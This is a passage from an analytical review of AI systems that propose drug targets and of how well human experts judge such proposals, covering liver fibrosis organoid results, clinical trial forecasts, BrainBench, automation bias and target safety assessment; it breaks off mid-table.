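According to the preprint, experts picked three of the system's 15 top-ranked hypotheses for further work. Later accounts play down this step. *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, the journal paper from Peltz's group, presents three targets as Co-Scientist's recommendation. In Google DeepMind's *Uncovering repurposed medicines to fight liver fibrosis* (2026), Peltz asks for three candidates and receives them, with no mention of the 12 other hypotheses that experts had passed over.

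Peltz had also narrowed the search before Co-Scientist began. He told Dolan (2025), in *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery*, that the team used a single, carefully prepared prompt that specified epigenomic effects and his laboratory's organoids. The system therefore did not have to identify a promising area of biology or an experiment the laboratory could run.

For comparison, Peltz chose two epigenomic targets himself, EZH2 and SMARCA2/4, after reviewing the literature. Drugs against EZH2 had reduced liver fibrosis in two kinds of mice, and SMARCA2/4 interacts with proteins that are active in scarred livers. Dolan reports that Peltz picked these targets because they had more published support than the AI's suggestions.

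The team grew the organoids from human stem cells engineered so that any cell making collagen, the main protein in scars, would glow. On day 13 they added TGFβ, a protein that triggers scarring, either alone or with a drug. They measured the glow repeatedly and counted cell nuclei to see whether the drug was poisoning the tissue.

| Target | Chosen by | Drugs tested | Result in organoids |
|---|---|---|---|
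| HDACs | Co-Scientist | Vorinostat | Blocked scarring without toxicity |
| BRD4 | Co-Scientist | JQ1, I-BET762, ZEN-3694 | All three blocked scarring without toxicity |
| DNMT1 | Co-Scientist | GSK3685032 | No reduction in scarring, and toxic |
| EZH2 | Peltz | GSK126 | No reduction in scarring |
| SMARCA2/4 | Peltz | PFI-3 | No reduction in scarring |

This result is weak evidence that the AI chooses targets better than scientists do, though people often describe it as the AI beating the scientist two to nil. If all five targets were equally promising and two happened to work, both would be among the AI's three 30% of the time. The human choices also came from one person, who picked two targets for an experiment he was running himself. A panel of liver specialists might have chosen better.

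The test of SMARCA2/4 may not have been fair either. PFI-3 binds to one part of the protein but doesn't block the part that rearranges DNA packaging, and cancer researchers had found by 2015 that the drug fails to reproduce the effects of removing the protein. PFI-3's failure in the organoids is therefore weak evidence against Peltz's choice.

A liver doctor would probably object first that the team gave each drug at the same time as the TGFβ. The experiment therefore tested whether the drugs prevent scarring, but patients usually see a doctor after scars have formed. Peltz told Dolan that his laboratory was now testing whether vorinostat can reduce existing fibrosis. The organoids also lacked immune cells, which matter in many liver diseases. Twelve of the paper's 21 authors worked for Google's parent company, Alphabet, although none of those twelve produced the experimental data.

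The most widely repeated number from this work, 91%, refers to vorinostat's effect on chromatin, the packaging of DNA. TGFβ changed how accessible 636 genes were, and with vorinostat the number of changed genes was 91% lower. Google DeepMind describes this as blocking 91% of a damage response that can drive liver scarring, which makes it sound like a 91% reduction in scarring. The BRD4 inhibitor reduced that number by only 43% and still blocked scarring, so the percentage is a poor guide to how well a drug would treat the disease.

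### How new the liver targets were

Gottweis and colleagues called the three liver targets novel. Peltz's paper similarly states that nobody had considered vorinostat as a treatment for liver fibrosis, but it cites earlier experiments in which the drug made scar-forming liver cells less active in a dish and reduced fibrosis in rodents. Dolan reports that Peltz searched a database of more than 180,000 papers on liver fibrosis and found seven that mentioned vorinostat, two of which had directly studied it for the disease.

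The claim is weaker for BRD4. In 2015, Ning Ding and colleagues published *BRD4 is a novel therapeutic target for liver fibrosis*, which included experiments with JQ1, one of the drugs Peltz's team later used. Steven O'Reilly of the biotechnology company Alcyomics told New Scientist in 2025 that the drugs were already well known to reduce fibrosis and that the result contained nothing new.

O'Reilly is right about the drug classes, but picking two neglected ideas out of an enormous literature can still be useful. A patient would not care whether the idea was new, but novelty matters for estimating a hit rate, because candidates with encouraging results in mice should succeed more often than candidates without them. A laboratory that wants unfamiliar targets should therefore expect a success rate lower than two in three. However, EZH2 also had good results in mice, and its inhibitor had no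 effect in the organoids.

### A drug for the retina and two cancer targets

*Robin* (2025) describes a system from the research organisation FutureHouse that proposes drugs, interprets the laboratory's results and then proposes more. Its developers asked it for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of gradual sight loss. A layer of cells behind the retina swallows debris shed by the retina's light-sensing cells. Robin suggested helping these cells swallow more by blocking an enzyme called ROCK. After several rounds of tests, the most effective compound was ripasudil, a glaucoma drug prescribed in Japan. Clinical Laboratory International reports that human analysts reached the same conclusions as Robin from the same raw data.

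Robin nominated its drugs through a tournament judged by a language model, so the result is evidence about the program's ranking much more than about expert selection. Robin's developers suggest that bringing this evaluation closer to human scientific judgement might produce good hypotheses more reliably. Before the experiment, an ophthalmologist would have asked whether a glaucoma drop, which acts near the front of the eye, could reach the retina at the back, where a drug for macular degeneration has to act. It is also uncertain whether making cells swallow more debris would save sight.

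According to Nature Asia, nobody had previously proposed the drug for this condition. The developers claim to be first only for the dry form of the disease and for this effect on debris, and they acknowledge that other researchers had suggested ROCK inhibitors for the wet form. An earlier laboratory study, *Ripasudil alleviated the inflammation of RPE cells by targeting the miR-136-5p/ROCK/NLRP3 pathway*, had tested ripasudil on the same type of cell and discussed macular degeneration.

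OriGene, a multi-agent system described in a 2025 preprint by its developers, proposed different targets: GPR160 for liver cancer and ARG2 for colorectal cancer. Acting on these targets had anti-tumour effects in organoids and tumour fragments from patients. Such samples are a harder test than a standard cell line because they keep more of the original tumour's structure. OriGene adjusts its methods in response to human and experimental feedback, so people had some influence on what it proposed. But the preprint's summary mentions only the two successes, not how many other targets the team considered or why these two were chosen. The results would be much less impressive if the team had tested fifty targets than if it had tested only these two.

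### Rentosertib in patients

Rentosertib, Insilico's drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, has progressed the furthest. *The Millennia-Long Development of Drugs Associated with the 80-Year-Old Artificial Intelligence Story* describes how the company found its target, TNIK. Insilico trained its models on data up to a fixed date, including molecular measurements from patients, scientific reports and trial results. The models then predicted which targets would attract interest later. The company applied filters that favoured kinases and receptors, protein families that drugs can often act on, and targets that were suitable for a small molecule and novel enough to patent.

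The resulting shortlist included TNIK. The company's scientists chose the filters, partly for commercial reasons, but it is unclear who picked TNIK from it or whether a lung specialist helped decide.

Insilico first tested the drug's safety in 78 healthy volunteers, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*. The phase IIa trial followed in China. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* reports that researchers randomly assigned 71 patients, who continued their usual medicines, to a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks. Some patients had liver toxicity, diarrhoea or low potassium, but the investigators judged the drug safe and tolerable.

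*The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that forced vital capacity, a measure of breathing capacity, rose by 98.4 mL in patients taking 60 mg of the drug a day and fell by 20.3 mL in those taking a placebo. The difference of about 119 mL is encouraging and would matter to patients if it lasted, because people with this disease often lose around 200 mL a year.

But each group had only about 18 patients. The trial report gives a 95% interval of roughly 11 to 186 mL for the change at the highest dose and −116 to 76 mL for the placebo, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 240 mL. Twelve weeks is also short for a disease that progresses over years. Insilico has planned a similar 60-patient trial in the United States, but it will also be too small to settle the question.

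A successful large trial would be much stronger evidence for TNIK than any organoid result. It would still be only one success, and TNIK is well known partly because it got this far. Judging how well Insilico selects targets would also require knowing what happened to the other targets on its shortlists.

### An audit of three hypotheses from KOSMOS

In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) checked three of an AI system's hypotheses about radiation against data, without running new experiments. The system, KOSMOS, autonomously searches the literature and analyses data. For each hypothesis, Nusrat and Nusrat rebuilt the analysis and compared KOSMOS's genes with thousands of randomly chosen gene sets.

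KOSMOS had predicted that cells with more active DNA-repair genes would respond more strongly to radiation through p53, a protein that helps damaged cells stop dividing or die. In four cell lines, the correlation was weak and in the opposite direction, and 76% of the random sets had a correlation at least as strong. Nusrat and Nusrat call the hypothesis false, which slightly overstates the result. With only four cell lines, a perfect ranking in either direction would occur by chance about 8% of the time, so this dataset could never have provided good evidence for the hypothesis. A reviewer could have rejected the analysis for that reason alone.

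The second hypothesis was that the activity of two genes predicts how strongly breast cancer cells respond to radiation. One gene, OGT, predicted the response no better than many random genes. The other, CDO1, had a correlation of 0.70 across 16 cell lines, which only 0.39% of random genes matched. Nusrat and Nusrat count CDO1 as a well-supported discovery. But at that rate, about 78 of the 20,000 human genes would do as well, and KOSMOS had analysed the same data. If it found CDO1 by looking for strong correlations, finding a strong correlation again in those data confirms very little.

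The third was a set of 12 genes to predict whose prostate cancer would return after radiotherapy and hormone treatment. It correctly identified which of two patients had the earlier recurrence about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Fewer than 2% of random gene sets did as well. By another measure, the size of the difference in risk, 37% of random sets did at least as well, so Nusrat and Nusrat consider the result uncertain.

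The audit's summary lists one success, one failure and one uncertain result, but omits the failure of OGT. These results can't be usefully compared with the three successes among Co-Scientist's five leukaemia drugs, because the audit tested statistical claims about genes, while the leukaemia work tested drugs' effects on cells. The audit is useful mainly because the checks required few resources and KOSMOS had presented all three ideas persuasively. A laboratory could run similar checks before asking for clinician review, preferably on data that the AI system had not seen.

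### The candidates nobody tested

The laboratories did not test the candidates that the experts passed over, so the successes described above do not by themselves show that expert review works.

Three of the five leukaemia candidates that oncologists chose from Co-Scientist's 30 worked, but this result doesn't show how well the oncologists chose, because it would be the same however many of the other 25 would have worked. If 15 of those would have worked, the oncologists did no better than random choice. If only two would have, someone choosing at random would match the oncologists' result only about 2% of the time, and their judgement would look very good.

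Doctors call this problem verification bias when it occurs in studies of medical tests. If only people with a positive scan have a biopsy, nobody finds out how many cancers the scan missed. Similarly, testing only approved candidates provides their hit rate, but not the share of valid candidates that reviewers approve (s) or the share of invalid ones that they reject (t).

The hit rates themselves are also very uncertain.

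| Candidates | Worked | 95% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia drugs chosen by oncologists | 3 of 5 | 15% to 95% |
| Leukaemia drugs with no earlier evidence | 1 of 3 | 1% to 91% |
| Co-Scientist's liver targets | 2 of 3 | 9% to 99% |
| Peltz's liver targets | 0 of 2 | 0% to 84% |

Even these intervals are too optimistic, because they are calculated as if the candidates were a random sample of those that experts might choose. Researchers are more likely to publish projects that worked, and companies are more likely to publicise them.

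The 25 untested leukaemia drugs should also not all be described as rejected, because the oncologists had to choose a handful and may have thought that others were nearly as good. A study of their judgement would have to ask them to assess every candidate.

### A study that would measure selection

Such a study would be fairly simple. Reviewers would approve or reject every candidate on a list and record their reasons. A laboratory would then test all the approved candidates and a random sample of the rejected ones, using the same method and a definition of success fixed in advance. The people running the tests would not know which candidates the reviewers had approved.

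Let a be the number of approved candidates that succeed, b the number of successes in the sample of rejected ones, and f the fraction of rejected candidates that the laboratory tested. The estimated share of valid candidates that reviewers approved is

s = a / (a + b / f)

For example, suppose reviewers approve 60 of 200 candidates, and the laboratory tests those 60 and half of the 140 rejected ones. If 12 approved candidates and 4 rejected ones succeed, the full set of 140 rejected candidates probably included about 8 valid ones. The reviewers approved 12 of about 20 valid candidates, or about 60%, and correctly rejected about 132 of 180 invalid ones, or 73%. At the $1,400 per test assumed earlier for the approval gate, the 130 tests would cost $182,000.

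The difference between a 20% hit rate among approved candidates and 6% among rejected ones would be fairly convincing, since chance would produce a gap that large in only one or two of 100 such studies. But the estimate of s would still be rough, with a plausible range of about 43% to 75%.

The study should also compare the experts' choices with the AI system's own ranking. If the experts mostly approve candidates that the system ranked highly, their choices may do well even if their review adds nothing to the ranking. The laboratory could check this by comparing approved and rejected candidates that had similar ranks. For a test as easy to pass as killing cancer cells, it should also include some drugs chosen at random, to find out how often such drugs pass.

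A cell experiment can test only some of the reviewers' reasons for rejecting a drug. Suppose an oncologist rejects cerivastatin because of the muscle damage that led to its withdrawal, and the drug then kills leukaemia cells. A simple count would record a false rejection, even though the oncologist never doubted that the drug would kill the cells. A study should therefore count a rejection as a mistake only if the reviewer predicted that the experiment would fail. Only later studies can show whether an objection about side effects was right, and for many drugs nobody will run them.

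### Simulated biobanks with known answers

Researchers can use simulation to learn about every rejected candidate without testing any of them. In *DrugTargetWorld*, Margolis, Schmiedmayer and colleagues (2026) created 20 artificial biobanks, each with genetic data, health records and measurements of 2,941 proteins for 54,000 imaginary people, a fifth of whom also have simulated heart scans. They decided in advance which proteins, usually between two and six, cause heart disease in each biobank, and hid this information.

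The biobanks also contain deliberately misleading proteins. Some rise because of the disease, and others appear harmful only because body weight affects both the protein and the heart. Every biobank also has a protein that makes the heart look better on scans but raises the risk of death. Relying on the scans would be the same kind of mistake that torcetrapib's developers made when they relied on HDL cholesterol.

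An AI agent receives the data and has up to 30 turns to analyse it. Depending on its budget, it can also buy virtual experiments. A cell experiment costs $150,000 and detects only immediate effects, while a $400,000 experiment that reduces the protein in a living body follows the effects for five years. The agent then names the proteins it considers causes of the disease and chooses whether a drug should block or activate each one. The largest part of the score, 30 points out of 100, is

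30 × recall × precision

Recall is the share of the true causes that the agent named, and precision is the share of the named proteins that are true causes. An agent that names six proteins, including three of the four true causes, gets 30 × 0.75 × 0.5, or about 11 points. An agent loses 30 points if it recommends the protein that improves scans but shortens lives, on the ground that it would help people survive.

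Margolis and colleagues tested nine language models. The best, Claude Opus 5, averaged 40 points out of 100, and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 35. Both found 64% of the true causes, but no model could reliably tell true causes from misleading proteins. This supports having someone else check an AI system's targets, at least when the evidence comes from a biobank. It does not establish that clinicians would do better, because only AI agents took part.

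In a future version, researchers could give clinicians the agents' proposals and supporting analyses, ask which proposals deserve an experiment, and then look up every answer, including those for the rejected proteins. They could also collect far more data than a laboratory. Estimating s to within about 5 percentage points takes around 320 valid candidates. If 5% of candidates are valid, a laboratory would have to test about 6,400, at a cost of $9 million. About 80 simulated biobanks with four true causes each would supply as many valid candidates, and the main expense would be the reviewers' time.

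The results would apply to only part of a clinician's job. They could show whether reviewers notice a biased comparison, or a treatment that improves a scan without helping patients. But the simulated diseases contain only the causes and traps that their designers thought of. The proteins also have invented labels such as PROT_0412, so that AI agents cannot look up the answers in published work. A cardiologist reviewing PROT_0412 therefore cannot know what it does in the kidney, or remember that an earlier drug against it made patients ill.

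## Experiments on the accuracy and bias of expert judgement

Researchers have tested experts on tasks similar to target review, such as predicting whether a published experiment will replicate or whether a clinical trial will succeed. Other experiments have tested whether AI-written material distorts doctors' judgement. Only one of the studies below asked anyone to choose drug targets, so the other results apply to target review indirectly.

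### Cancer researchers predicting replications

Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman (2017), in *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, asked 138 cancer researchers and 58 trainees about six mouse experiments that the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology planned to repeat. Several tested claims like those a target reviewer sees. One paper identified CD47, a protein that stops immune cells from eating tumour cells, as a target in solid tumours. Two others concerned the BET proteins, the family that includes BRD4, one of Co-Scientist's liver targets. In another, a program matched cimetidine, a heartburn drug, to lung cancer by comparing drugs' effects on gene activity with the gene activity of diseases.

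For each experiment, participants gave the probability that the repeat would find a statistically significant effect in the same direction, and the probability that the effect would be at least as large as the original. The researchers scored these forecasts with a standard measure:

Brier score = average of (forecast − result)²

The result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

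On average, the experts gave a 75% chance of a significant result and a 50% chance of an effect as large as the original. Five of the experiments had results by the time of the analysis, and none had produced a significant result or an effect as large as the original. The experts' average Brier score was 0.40, and only about a fifth of them did better than 0.25. Excluding answers of exactly 50%, four out of five forecasts about significance were above 50%. Reviewers who approved every experiment they thought more likely than not to succeed would have approved most of these.

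Specialist knowledge did not make researchers' predictions more accurate. They did slightly worse on experiments in their own area than on others, though the difference could be due to chance. Trainees were about as accurate overall as the researchers. The more confident researchers were, the worse they did. Highly cited researchers did better, mainly because they were more pessimistic. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that specialists concentrate on the details of an experiment and forget how often experiments of that kind fail.

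The study measured optimism much better than skill, because no experiment succeeded and someone who predicted failure every time without reading anything would have scored a perfect 0. It also defined failure strictly. Two of the replications that counted as failures found much smaller effects that, when pooled with the original data, still pointed to a real effect. Only 6% of the invited experts took part.

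The results therefore suggest that reviewers approve too many invalid candidates, but they do not show how many valid ones reviewers reject. Kane and Kimmelman (2021), in *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?*, compare early cancer research as a whole to a diagnostic machine that selects which ideas go on to trials. They conclude that it advances many findings that do not replicate, and they list how it handles real effects as an open question.

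### Doctors predicting clinical trials

Clinical trials are a fairer test of expert forecasts because some succeed. In one experiment, 137 oncologists forecast whether five randomised trials in their own specialty would meet their main goal. Their average forecast was 34%, close to the actual success rate of about 40%, but they could not tell which trials would succeed. This ability is usually measured by the AUC, the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. The oncologists' AUC was 0.52, and guessing gives 0.5. Their Brier score, a measure of forecast error, was 0.29. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, and a simple formula that used past success rates scored 0.19.

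A later experiment had a better result. Doussau, Kane and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of feedback training on prediction of cancer clinical trial results*, collected 1,217 forecasts about 25 trials from 148 specialists in breast cancer, leukaemia and lymphoma. The forecasts had an AUC of 0.70 to 0.73 and a Brier score of 0.21 to 0.22. They were also well calibrated, meaning that trials succeeded about as often as the specialists' probabilities implied.

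It is hard to say why these specialists did so much better. They worked on different cancers, and 25 trials is a small sample even with more than a thousand forecasts, because all forecasts about a trial are scored against the same result. Beating a forecaster who always says 50% is also easy. If 30% of trials succeed, someone who answers 30% every time gets a Brier score of 0.21 without knowing anything about any particular trial.

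Scientists tend to be too optimistic about the trials they lead. In *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022) surveyed the scientists in charge of newly registered trials.

| What investigators predicted about their own trial | Average forecast | How often it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Significant result on the main outcome | 60% | 43% |
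| Full recruitment of patients | 79% | 43% |
| Completion on time | 72% | 13% |

The investigators were still moderately good at separating successes from failures on the main outcome, with an AUC of 0.76 across 104 trials. A laboratory could therefore use a project leader's ranking of several targets but give little weight to the leader's estimate of how likely each one is to work. It should also get cost and time estimates from someone else.

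By the time a drug reaches a large trial, researchers have usually given it to people, and specialists may have heard how those patients did. Reviewers of new targets lack this advantage, so clinicians would probably predict the results of cell experiments on unfamiliar proteins less accurately than the better of these groups of doctors predicted trial results.

Broad forecasts about medicine have turned out better. *Development of a Group Judgment Process for Forecasts of Health Care Innovations* (Shekelle and Goldman, 2018) checked what a panel of research and clinical experts had predicted in 2001 about Alzheimer's and heart disease. A second panel judged 15 of the 17 predictions close to correct or correct in direction, although the first panel had missed three breakthroughs. But predicting that a field will advance is easier than predicting that a particular protein will be a good target,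 and "correct in direction" is a standard that could be applied generously.

### BrainBench

A language model might forecast experimental results better than experts do. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a benchmark called BrainBench. Each of its 200 questions presents the original abstract of a recent neuroscience paper and a coherent version with altered results, for instance with "decreases" changed to "increases". The task is to pick the original.

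The 171 human experts were right 63.4% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Counting only the answers from people with the most expertise on the question raised this to just 66.2%. Fifteen language models averaged 81.4%. Luo and colleagues took the version that was more probable according to each model as its answer, so the models did not explain their choices. Both the models and the experts were more often right when they were more confident.

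The models had probably not memorised the papers, since standard checks found no sign of it. They also did much worse when given only the sentences with the results, so they must have used the background and methods as well. However, *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) found that models trained on text written backwards also excelled at BrainBench. The models may therefore succeed by detecting statistical patterns in scientific writing, without anything like a biologist's understanding of mechanism. If so, their answers would be just as accurate, but it would be harder to know whether they would do as well on a new kind of question.

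Target review differs from BrainBench in at least two ways. Scientists write an abstract after they know the results, so even its opening sentences may contain hints about the findings, which a proposal for an experiment that nobody has run cannot. In BrainBench, one of the two versions of each abstract is also always correct, whereas most of the candidates on a reviewer's list may be wrong.

### Could a model replace the reviewer?

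These results translate roughly into the approval gate's s (valid candidates approved) and t (invalid ones rejected). An accuracy on a two-way choice can be read as an AUC. If forecasters' scores for successes and failures follow bell curves of equal width, and the cut-off is equally strict on both, an AUC of A corresponds to

s = t = Φ(Φ⁻¹(A) / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

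| Forecasters | Task | AUC | Equivalent s and t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 137 oncologists | Cancer trials | 0.52 | 51% |
| 171 neuroscientists | BrainBench | 0.63 | 60% |
| 148 cancer specialists | Cancer trials | 0.70–0.73 | 64–67% |
| 104 principal investigators | Their own trials | 0.76 | 69% |
| 15 language models | BrainBench | 0.81 | 74% |

The earlier example of a gate assumed 70%, which is about the best that any of these human groups achieved. Results in different rows are not directly comparable because the tasks differ in difficulty.

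Other comparisons are also mixed. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, asked GPT-4 and 119 experts to forecast the results of a large behavioural experiment. The correlation between forecast and actual effects was 0.89 for GPT-4, 0.87 for the experts' combined forecasts, and only 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5. The review *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* describes a program that predicts drug approvals with an AUC of 0.78 to 0.81. That looks more accurate than the doctors' forecasts, but the program's most useful inputs included trial outcomes, which did not yet exist when the doctors made their forecasts.

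The BrainBench models date from 2023 or earlier, and current ones are far more capable. Repeating the test with the same questions would prove little, because the papers may well be in a new model's training data. A fair test of a current model would use biomedical experiments with unpublished results and give clinicians the same proposals.

Even a model that predicts experiments better than a doctor may be a poor choice as the only reviewer. On BrainBench, the same questions tended to be difficult for different models, with an average correlation of 0.75 between models. The correlation between models and experts was only 0.15, though this is probably an underestimate because each question had only about five human answers. If one language model reviews a target proposed by another, it may well miss mistakes that a human could catch, even if the human is less accurate overall.

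Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, tested whether this helps in practice. They used 100 BrainBench questions and three versions of Llama 2, an old open model, and combined the judgements in a weighted sum:

log-odds that version A is the original = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …

Each c is one judge's confidence, positive for version A and negative for version B, and each w is a weight learned from other questions. Adding a human improved every team of models, although the humans were less accurate than the models. A human also helped a model more than a second model did. The benefit largely disappeared when the sum left out confidence, so a form on which reviewers can only "approve" or "reject" loses useful information. Yáñez and colleagues chose models that were only slightly better than the humans, and warn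 that a much better model might gain nothing from a human partner.

Clinicians also judge side effects and usefulness to patients, which no forecast of a cell experiment covers.

### Ideas before and after someone carries them out

*The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si et al., 2025) compared ratings of research ideas with ratings of the finished work. In an earlier study, experts had judged ideas written by an AI system to be more novel than ideas written by human researchers. In the 2025 study, 43 researchers each received a randomly assigned idea, written by either an AI or a human, and spent more than 100 hours carrying it out. Reviewers then judged the resulting papers without knowing where the ideas had come from.

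Scores for the AI system's ideas fell more than scores for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality, and the human ideas ended up scoring higher on many measures. Experts reading the proposals had overrated the AI's ideas.

These were computing projects about language models, so we can't infer from them how large the drop would be for drug targets. But the allocation was random and the reviewers were blinded, which makes this better evidence than most of the rating studies. It suggests that a laboratory should not directly compare the scores of AI and human proposals until it knows how both kinds perform in experiments.

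### Doctors who follow wrong advice

A reviewer may trust an AI system too much and accept a claim they would otherwise have questioned. Researchers usually test this in diagnosis, because they know the right answer there and can plant errors.

In a randomised trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors six written cases and optional advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Those doctors scored about 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others. All 44 had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, so knowing in general that models make mistakes did not fully protect the doctors given flawed advice.

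Explanations may not protect clinicians from a biased model. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, showed 457 clinicians cases of sudden breathing failure. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by about 11 percentage points. Some clinicians also saw which parts of the X-ray the model had used, which should have exposed the bias, but this made no significant difference to their accuracy.

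Excessive trust could be a bigger problem in target review than in diagnosis, because a false claim about an obscure protein may not conflict with anything the reviewer knows, whereas a wrong diagnosis conflicts with things a doctor has learned. But a reviewer who has hours to read a file can check more than a doctor working through six cases under time pressure. These trials don't show which effect is larger.

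### Distrust and failed blinding

Reviewers can also judge advice too harshly because it is labelled as AI. In *Do as AI say*, Susanne Gaube and colleagues (2021) gave doctors advice about chest X-rays and varied only whether it appeared to come from an AI system or a human expert. Radiologists rated the same advice as lower in quality when it carried the AI label, yet wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy under either label. Reviewers who rate AI advice poorly may therefore still follow it when it is wrong.

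People sometimes cite an older study as evidence of bias against AI. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Decision Support in Personalized Oncology*, Benary, Wang and colleagues (2023) invented ten patients with 59 genetic changes in their tumours. One physician and four language models suggested treatments for each patient. Members of a tumour board, a group of cancer specialists who discuss treatments for individual patients, then saw the suggestions without their sources. They easily recognised the AI's lists. On a ten-point scale of how likely a list was to come from a model, they gave the AI's lists a median of 7.5 to 8 and the physician's a median of 2. They preferred the physician's list in 37 of 43 answers.

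The AI's lists were worse, so this is not clear evidence of prejudice. The members often objected to the references, and 27 of the 85 trial numbers that ChatGPT supplied did not exist. A later version of ChatGPT invented only one of 17, so the study is weak evidence of how specialists would react to current models. The board also credited the models with two useful options that the physician had missed. The study's most relevant finding for target review is that removing the names from proposals may not hide who wrote them.

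Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues (2026), in *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, used more careful blinding. Five hospital doctors in Israel first put 25 of their own clinical questions to GPT-4o, GPT-o1 and the medical system OpenEvidence, and rated the answers. They then submitted 25 new questions to researchers, who returned three AI answers and one human answer to each, all in the same layout, length and style. The doctors rated these without knowing the source of each answer. The median rating for AI answers was 4 out of 5 in both rounds.

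Blinding may still make a difference. The questions and the person operating the models both changed between the two stages, and these changes could have offset an effect of blinding. There were also only five raters. In the blinded stage, the doctors rated the human answers somewhat higher for reliability, new information and clarity, but they answered eight questions about each response, and none of these differences would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons.

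More importantly, doctors' satisfaction was unrelated to whether the cited literature was accurate or relevant. Weak evidence can go unnoticed in a well-written answer whether a person or an AI wrote it, so the problem is not trust or distrust of AI as such. The doctors were not asked to check the references, and a busy reviewer of drug targets may not check them either. Someone should therefore check the citations before the file reaches the reviewers and tell them the results.

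### Chemists' confidence in their targets

The one experiment that used drug targets tested HAPPIER, a program that displays proteins as a network and marks those likely to affect a disease and to bind a given drug. Jeon and colleagues recruited ten medicinal chemists and gave them 30 minutes to find proteins through which a drug might influence tau, a protein that forms tangles in Alzheimer's disease. Five chemists used HAPPIER, and the other five used Google and two standard databases.

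| | With HAPPIER | With existing tools |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of proteins proposed | 9.4 | 2.0 |
| Average confidence (1 to 7) | 4.6 | 2.6 |

No laboratory tested the proposals, so nobody knows whether the extra confidence was justified. The program may have helped the chemists find better evidence or made ordinary candidates look convincing. Unjustified confidence would be expensive, because testing all the proposals at $1,400 each would cost $65,800 for the HAPPIER group and $14,000 for the other group.

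The chemists were most confident about proteins they had found while exploring and returned to while narrowing their choices. Jeon and colleagues see this as a benefit of the program. But people may also return to a protein because they already like it, and studying anything longer tends to make it feel more familiar. Comparing proteins sometimes reduced confidence, as a good review should when the alternatives have stronger evidence. One chemist became less sure of a protein called MARK4 after seeing such alternatives.

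None of the program's three criteria covered clinical relevance. One of the proteins it proposed was GSK3B. Tideglusib, a drug that blocks GSK3B, had already failed to help patients in a phase II Alzheimer's trial. That failure does not rule the protein out, but a neurologist would have wanted to discuss it before anyone paid for another experiment.

### Remedies

A common suggestion is that reviewers record a judgement before they see the AI's reasoning. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a judgement first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. This practice reduces the AI's influence without making people better at telling good advice from bad, so it is most useful when the AI is often wrong, as is normal in target review.

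For a new target, the reviewer could first receive only the protein, the disease and the proposed direction of effect, with time to look up independent sources. The reviewer would write down a probability of success, then read the AI's case and write down a new estimate. If the second estimate is usually much higher and the experiments do not support the increase, the laboratory will know that the AI's explanations are persuading reviewers more than they should.

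Blinding can stop reviewers from marking a proposal down because of its label, but it cannot help them spot a false claim. The tumour-board study suggests asking reviewers to guess the source of each proposal, since blinding has failed if they usually guess correctly. Having one editor rewrite AI and human proposals in the same style should make guessing harder. The editor must not repair weak arguments.

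*Wisdom of the silicon crowd* explains that averaging scores relies on independent and unbiased judgements. Averaging the 137 oncologists' forecasts improved their Brier score from 0.29 to 0.25, but the averaged forecasts still identified the successful trials no better than guessing would.

Numerical forecasts make it possible to find such problems, provided that someone later compares them with the results. The comparison needs care when success is rare. If 5% of candidates are valid, a reviewer who writes "5%" on every file will get a Brier score of 0.0475, which looks superb, although the forecasts cannot help anyone to choose between candidates. A laboratory should therefore calculate

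skill = 1 − (reviewer's Brier score / Brier score from always forecasting the usual success rate)

Under this formula, the reviewer who always writes "5%" gets zero, and anyone who does worse than that gets a negative score.

Feedback on their own accuracy might also help reviewers improve, but the evidence so far is discouraging. In the study by Doussau and colleagues, half of the specialists first practised on five completed trials and learned how accurate their forecasts had been, but their later forecasts were no better than those of the other half. Five trials may be too few to learn from. Reviewers of cell experiments could get results on dozens of candidates within a year, which would be a much better test of whether feedback works.

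## Safety problems that review catches and misses

A reviewer can correctly predict that a candidate will succeed in cells and still approve something that later injures patients. The choice of target determines some of a drug's harms before anyone designs the drug. If a protein helps a tumour grow but also renews the lining of the gut, every drug that blocks it well will tend to damage the gut. Redesigning the molecule cannot remove this on-target toxicity.

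The choice also affects what people look for later. Toxicologists choose their tests and trial doctors choose what to monitor based partly on what they have read about the target. If nobody has told them that the skin needs the target, they may not examine the skin closely until patients have lesions.

Reviewers of a new target can foresee some of the harms that could come from acting on the target itself. They can't foresee a drug's unintended effects on other proteins, because no molecule exists yet. For a repurposed drug, they can also check the label for known safety problems.

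### Target safety assessment

Drug companies call the search for on-target harms "target safety assessment". According to *ToxReporter*, which describes a search tool for this work, the assessment is becoming standard practice before chemists start on a compound. It helps a company choose between targets that look equally good and decide which safety tests to run alongside the first efficacy experiments.

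| Question | Where reviewers look | How the answer can mislead |
|---|---|---|
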